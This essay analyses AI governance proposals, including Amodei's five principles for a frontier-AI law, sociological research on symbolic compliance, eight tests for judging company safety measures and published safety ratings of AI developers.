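Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. It has no legal force, but it may still help evaluators in negotiations, because a company that signed it can't easily argue that outside review is unreasonable. The US government has already got Claude Fable 5 withdrawn, even though no federal law defined when a model is too dangerous or what a company must do to put it back on sale.

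### Amodei's five principles

In November Amodei proposed that Congress write such a law around five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarise them in more detail:

1. Risk assessments: a developer would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. It would have to disclose serious incidents publicly, but could share sensitive material only with evaluators or regulators.
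2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or organisations they license would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, through a defined administrative process.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer would have to give them employee-like access.
4. A speed limit: a developer would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to build more advanced ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
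5. Pacing: developers would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. According to thezvi, he also wrote that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits if it failed to take reasonable care. This position is much stronger than the bill Anthropic had drafted a month earlier. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agreed with many of the proposals but said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He suggested writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. That would be a good test, because the company would have to accept or reject specific powers over its own models.

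Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the plan trusts the regulator too much. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. The danger is real, because an official who can block a model for safety can also block it to punish a company that has displeased the president, or approve a dangerous model that belongs to a friend.

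The plan does divide some of this power. States could act if the federal regulator was too lenient, courts could still hold companies liable, and evaluators inside the companies could contradict an official who ignored their findings. These protections work better against a lenient regulator than against a vindictive one, since neither a state nor an evaluator could unblock a model. A company's main protection would be the administrative process, and Amodei's outline leaves most details of that process to Congress.

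Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object that even an honest regulator would fail because nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model might become. They argue that case-by-case approval could therefore let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Such a regulator would have formal authority, like the safety committee that approves what it doesn't understand, but the companies would keep most of the real authority. Embedded evaluators would help by giving the regulator information that didn't come from management.

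More information won't settle cases where the evidence is unclear. A regulator that has to prove a model is dangerous will let most models through. Requiring the developer to prove that a model is safe amounts to a ban if nobody knows how to do that. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed an outright ban on superintelligence, while Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. Lawmakers will have to decide who bears the burden of proof, and that choice may affect the pace of development more than any of the five principles.

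Choosing the evaluators is an easier problem. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June proposals would bar evaluators with financial ties to the developer and create a system to rate and assign the rest, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one. That would remove the main weakness of the current voluntary reviews.

Congress is unlikely to pass a strong version soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin points out that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections, but President Trump opposes binding AI rules. Overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. Wiblin sees signs that protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reports to Congress and some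 form of "kill switch" could win that much support.

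## Tests for telling meaningful governance from symbolic governance

Until Congress passes such a law, outsiders will mostly have to judge AI companies by the committees, promises and pauses the companies choose for themselves. Some of these change what a company does, while others may only make it look responsible. Sociologists have studied this difference since the 1970s in schools, government agencies and large corporations.

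### Rules that stay on paper

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often set up offices and procedures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Having them makes it easier to attract money and official approval. But following the procedures fully could interfere with the work, so the organisation keeps them on paper while its staff work much as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They observed that such organisations tend to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. They didn't think decoupling required fraud, because people inside usually assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly.

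Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to US civil rights law, which banned discrimination but didn't spell out how to comply. Many employers opened equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination policies, which showed attention to the law but didn't necessarily change whom they hired or promoted. Edelman and her colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted such offices and policies as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked. Employers had therefore helped define what obeying the law meant. AI developers could do the same under laws that let them write their own safety frameworks.

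In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling:

- Policy–practice decoupling: the organisation doesn't follow its own policy. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly never got close to its promised computing power, is an example.
- Means–ends decoupling: the organisation follows its policy, but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. A developer that delays every release for tests that can't detect the danger would be an example.

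Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to become more common as organisations faced more audits. An auditor can easily check that a test took place, but it is much harder to check that the test made anyone safer.

Symbolic governance consists of rules or bodies that signal care but don't change decisions. The term describes their effect rather than anyone's motive, so sincere people can set up a symbolic committee.

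### Share buybacks that companies announced but didn't carry out

Decoupling is usually hard to measure, but with share buybacks researchers can compare what a company announces with what it does. Investors tend to welcome the news that a company will buy its own shares from them, but the company can announce a programme and then buy few shares or none.

In *Decoupling policy from practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) followed share buyback programmes at large US corporations over six years to see which companies bought the shares. The study covered the late 1980s and early 1990s, when investors were pressing companies to show that they kept their managers under control. Companies were more likely to fail to carry out a programme if their top executives had power over the board, or if social ties or past experience had shown the people in charge that they could adopt a policy without acting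 on it.

Most share buyback announcements led to real purchases. Clifford Stephens and Michael Weisbach found that companies with programmes from the 1980s bought on average 74 to 82 per cent of the announced shares within three years. Investors had difficulty telling in advance which companies would follow through. According to Illinois News Bureau, a study of more than 7,600 programmes announced between 1980 and 2000 found that companies showing signs of financial distress were less likely to do so.

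Disclosure seems to have helped get companies to follow through on the share buybacks they announced. From January 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission made companies report each quarter how many of their shares they had bought. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open* (2007) tracked 365 programmes announced that year and found that companies had become more likely to complete them. Because the paper compares programmes before and after the rule, stronger profits or a different stock market could explain part of the change. But the rule didn't require companies to buy any shares, so the result is encouraging for people who want AI companies to disclose more.

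### Eight tests

An outsider can apply eight tests to an AI company's safety measure. The buyback research supports the tests about who decides, outside verification, and competition. The AI companies' record supports the rest.

1. A counterfactual cost: if the company gives up nothing, the measure may not have changed any decision.
2. A trigger fixed in advance: the company states beforehand what will make it act. Otherwise it can set the threshold just above whatever its newest model can do.
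3. Deciders who don't profit from going ahead: people whose shares or bonuses depend on a launch have a reason to find the evidence reassuring.
4. A default of stopping: work stops unless someone approves it. If the default is to continue, a reviewer who is busy or badly informed lets the model through by doing nothing.
5. Inputs measured against a stated total: the company says how much computing power or how many people it gives to safety, and out of how much. A percentage without a total can mean almost anything.
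6. Verification by outsiders: someone the company can't silence checks what it did.
7. A recorded refusal: on at least one known occasion, the rule or body stopped something that the company would otherwise have done. Until then, a formal power to refuse may be no more than that.
8. Survival when competition sharpens: the measure stays in force when keeping it becomes expensive. Nearly any promise survives while it costs nothing.

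A trigger has to be precise as well as early. Anthropic's threshold is "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. A numerical threshold would leave less to argue about. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked developers' commitments, recommended if-then promises even where people disagree about the risks.

Outside verification is most convincing when the reviewer is free to disagree publicly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part about AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions. When a company lets a reviewer publish such criticism, readers have some reason to believe that reviewer's praise.

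The table applies the tests to seven cases. "Partly" means the condition holds for part of the measure, and a dash means the test doesn't fit the case.

| Test | OpenAI's 20% compute pledge | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's 2023 pause promise | OpenAI's September 2026 halt | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's six-week delay | Anthropic's compute disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual cost | Partly | Not known | Partly | Partly | Probably | Probably | No |
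| Trigger fixed in advance | – | Partly | Partly | No | Not known | No | – |
| Deciders who don't profit | No | Partly | No | Not known | Not known | Not known | No |
| Default of stopping | No | Not known | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | – |
| Inputs against a stated total | Partly | No | – | Not known | – | Partly | Yes |
| Verification by outsiders | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Planned |
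| Recorded refusal | No | Not known | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Survival under competition | No | Not known | No | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

No known case combines a trigger fixed in advance with a recorded refusal. Anthropic's 2023 promise had the clearest trigger, but the company repealed the promise before it ever caused a pause. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped three times, but as far as outsiders know, no earlier promise required them to.

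Outsiders also don't know who had final authority over those three decisions. That makes it harder to predict what the companies will do next, because a management that chose to stop on its own can choose differently next time. OpenAI's committee does better here, since its members don't run the company. It is rated only "partly" because they sit on the board of a foundation whose charitable money depends on OpenAI's value.

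The 20 per cent pledge gets a "no" for refusals because the many requests executives refused were the safety team's own requests for more chips.

The entry for verification of Anthropic's delay would be the easiest "no" to change. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to data on training and computing power, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, described the decision to delay as recent, so METR was probably inside the company when Anthropic changed the date. METR's staff could confirm the delay in one sentence if they saw the original schedule and Anthropic let them.

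The compute disclosure is the only case that clearly passes the test on inputs, but it doesn't restrain Anthropic. The company could halve safety's share of compute next year and report the lower figure without breaking a promise.

### How the tests go wrong

A symbolic measure can pass some of these tests. A committee could have a refusal on record because it blocked a model that the company had little interest in selling. A company could fix a trigger in advance but set it so high that people would get hurt before any model reached it. The tests are also better at identifying policies that a company ignores than policies that don't work. For example, outsiders might confirm that a company gave a tenth of its chips to safety research, even if that research turned out to be useless.

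Good measures can fail these tests too. Checking a test environment's internet access could have prevented several of the 2026 intrusions, but it takes too little effort to pass the test on counterfactual cost. A committee may have no refusals on record because staff already meet its standards. OpenAI's September halt fails the test on triggers because it followed an incident nobody expected, but a company that stopped only for dangers it had foreseen would have kept training. A company that drops a rule under competition may have learned that the rule was bad, as Anthropic says it did.

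An announcement can be useful even if no action follows. SMU's *Why Do Some Firms Announce Stock Buybacks But Not Follow Through?* (2015) describes research by the finance scholar Stacey Jacobsen. Her explanation is that a company investors have overlooked may announce a buyback to make them look at it more closely. If they do, and the share price rises to what the company is worth, it no longer needs to buy the shares. A well-known company can't attract much more attention this way, so it has to buy the shares to be believed. OpenAI and Anthropic are well known, so another announcement from either is weak evidence. A small developer that publishes its first safety policy and invites criticism might deserve more credit.

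Counting passes makes the errors worse. Suppose that a meaningful measure passes each test 90 per cent of the time, that a symbolic one passes 40 per cent of the time, and that the results are independent. The share of each kind that an outsider accepts then depends on how many passes he requires:

| Passes required, out of eight | Meaningful measures accepted | Symbolic measures accepted |
|---|---|---|
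| Four | Over 99% | 41% |
| Six | 96% | 5% |
| Eight | 43% | Under 0.1% |

Requiring six passes looks excellent only if the results are assumed to be independent. A secretive company tends to fail on inputs, verification and refusals together, even if it is careful. The reason for a failure is more informative than the total number of passes. For example, a committee with no recorded refusal might still refuse the next dangerous model, but a promise the company has repealed no longer constrains it.

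Outsiders also have to decide how to score "not known", which fills 13 of the table's 56 cells. Counting it as a failure is unfair to a company with a good reason for secrecy, such as keeping thieves from learning how it protects its models. But leaving it out would reward companies for publishing as little as possible.

### Published ratings

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight safety commitments that the White House had obtained, most of them in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, so disclosing nothing counted as failure. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team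 settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did especially badly on protecting their models' weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average for that commitment is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract but 22.9 per cent in its results section. The lower figure must be right, because three companies earned two of the three available points and two others can have earned no more than one each, for a total of at most 8 points out of 48.

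The scores measure documents. Wang and colleagues left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so a company largely controlled its own score through what it published. Some points were also very easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they didn't make models that produce either.

The indicator for empowering trust and safety teams comes close to measuring real authority, because a company had to show that it gave such a team adequate resources or the power to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, did so. OpenAI failed on this indicator despite having the highest overall score. The paper also recommends that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to show whether they did anything they wouldn't have done anyway.

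The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, uses a broader range of evidence in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts used public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey, which four of the companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) didn't answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The July edition was still the latest on the institute's website in early December.

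| Company | White House commitments, to the end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | The index's grade for governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) | B |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | C |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C (2.01) | C- |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D- (0.87) | D- |
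| xAI | Not scored | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | F (0.33) | F |

The index measures some conduct, including how models perform on safety benchmarks, how companies respond to serious incidents and how they have treated whistleblowers. Most of its other indicators concern policies and publications. A few reward companies for cooperating with the institute, such as by answering its survey or endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

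The index's comments on who can stop a release are more useful than its grades. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the internal Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. It also criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause. But its evidence ends before the intrusions and pauses of the following months, so its grades can't reflect how the companies behaved when something went wrong.

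METR's report of 5 November 2026 relied much less on what a company chose to publish. METR is the "independent monitoring group" in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ETV Bharat. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, using internal data that included the company's own index of benchmark results. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

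Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October. Someone who relied on published results would have missed part of the acceleration.

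METR measured conduct, specifically the speed of research, so its estimate doesn't show how well a company governs safety. A company could double its pace and still have a committee that can stop it. The estimate does help in judging Anthropic's delay, because a company that makes two years of progress in one can lose six weeks and still be far ahead of its old schedule.

Readers can't fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted parts of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the report harder to verify, but said that publishing the details would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to speed up. That concern is reasonable, and it applies to almost any evidence detailed enough to show how a frontier developer behaves. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could read the unredacted report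 and say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.
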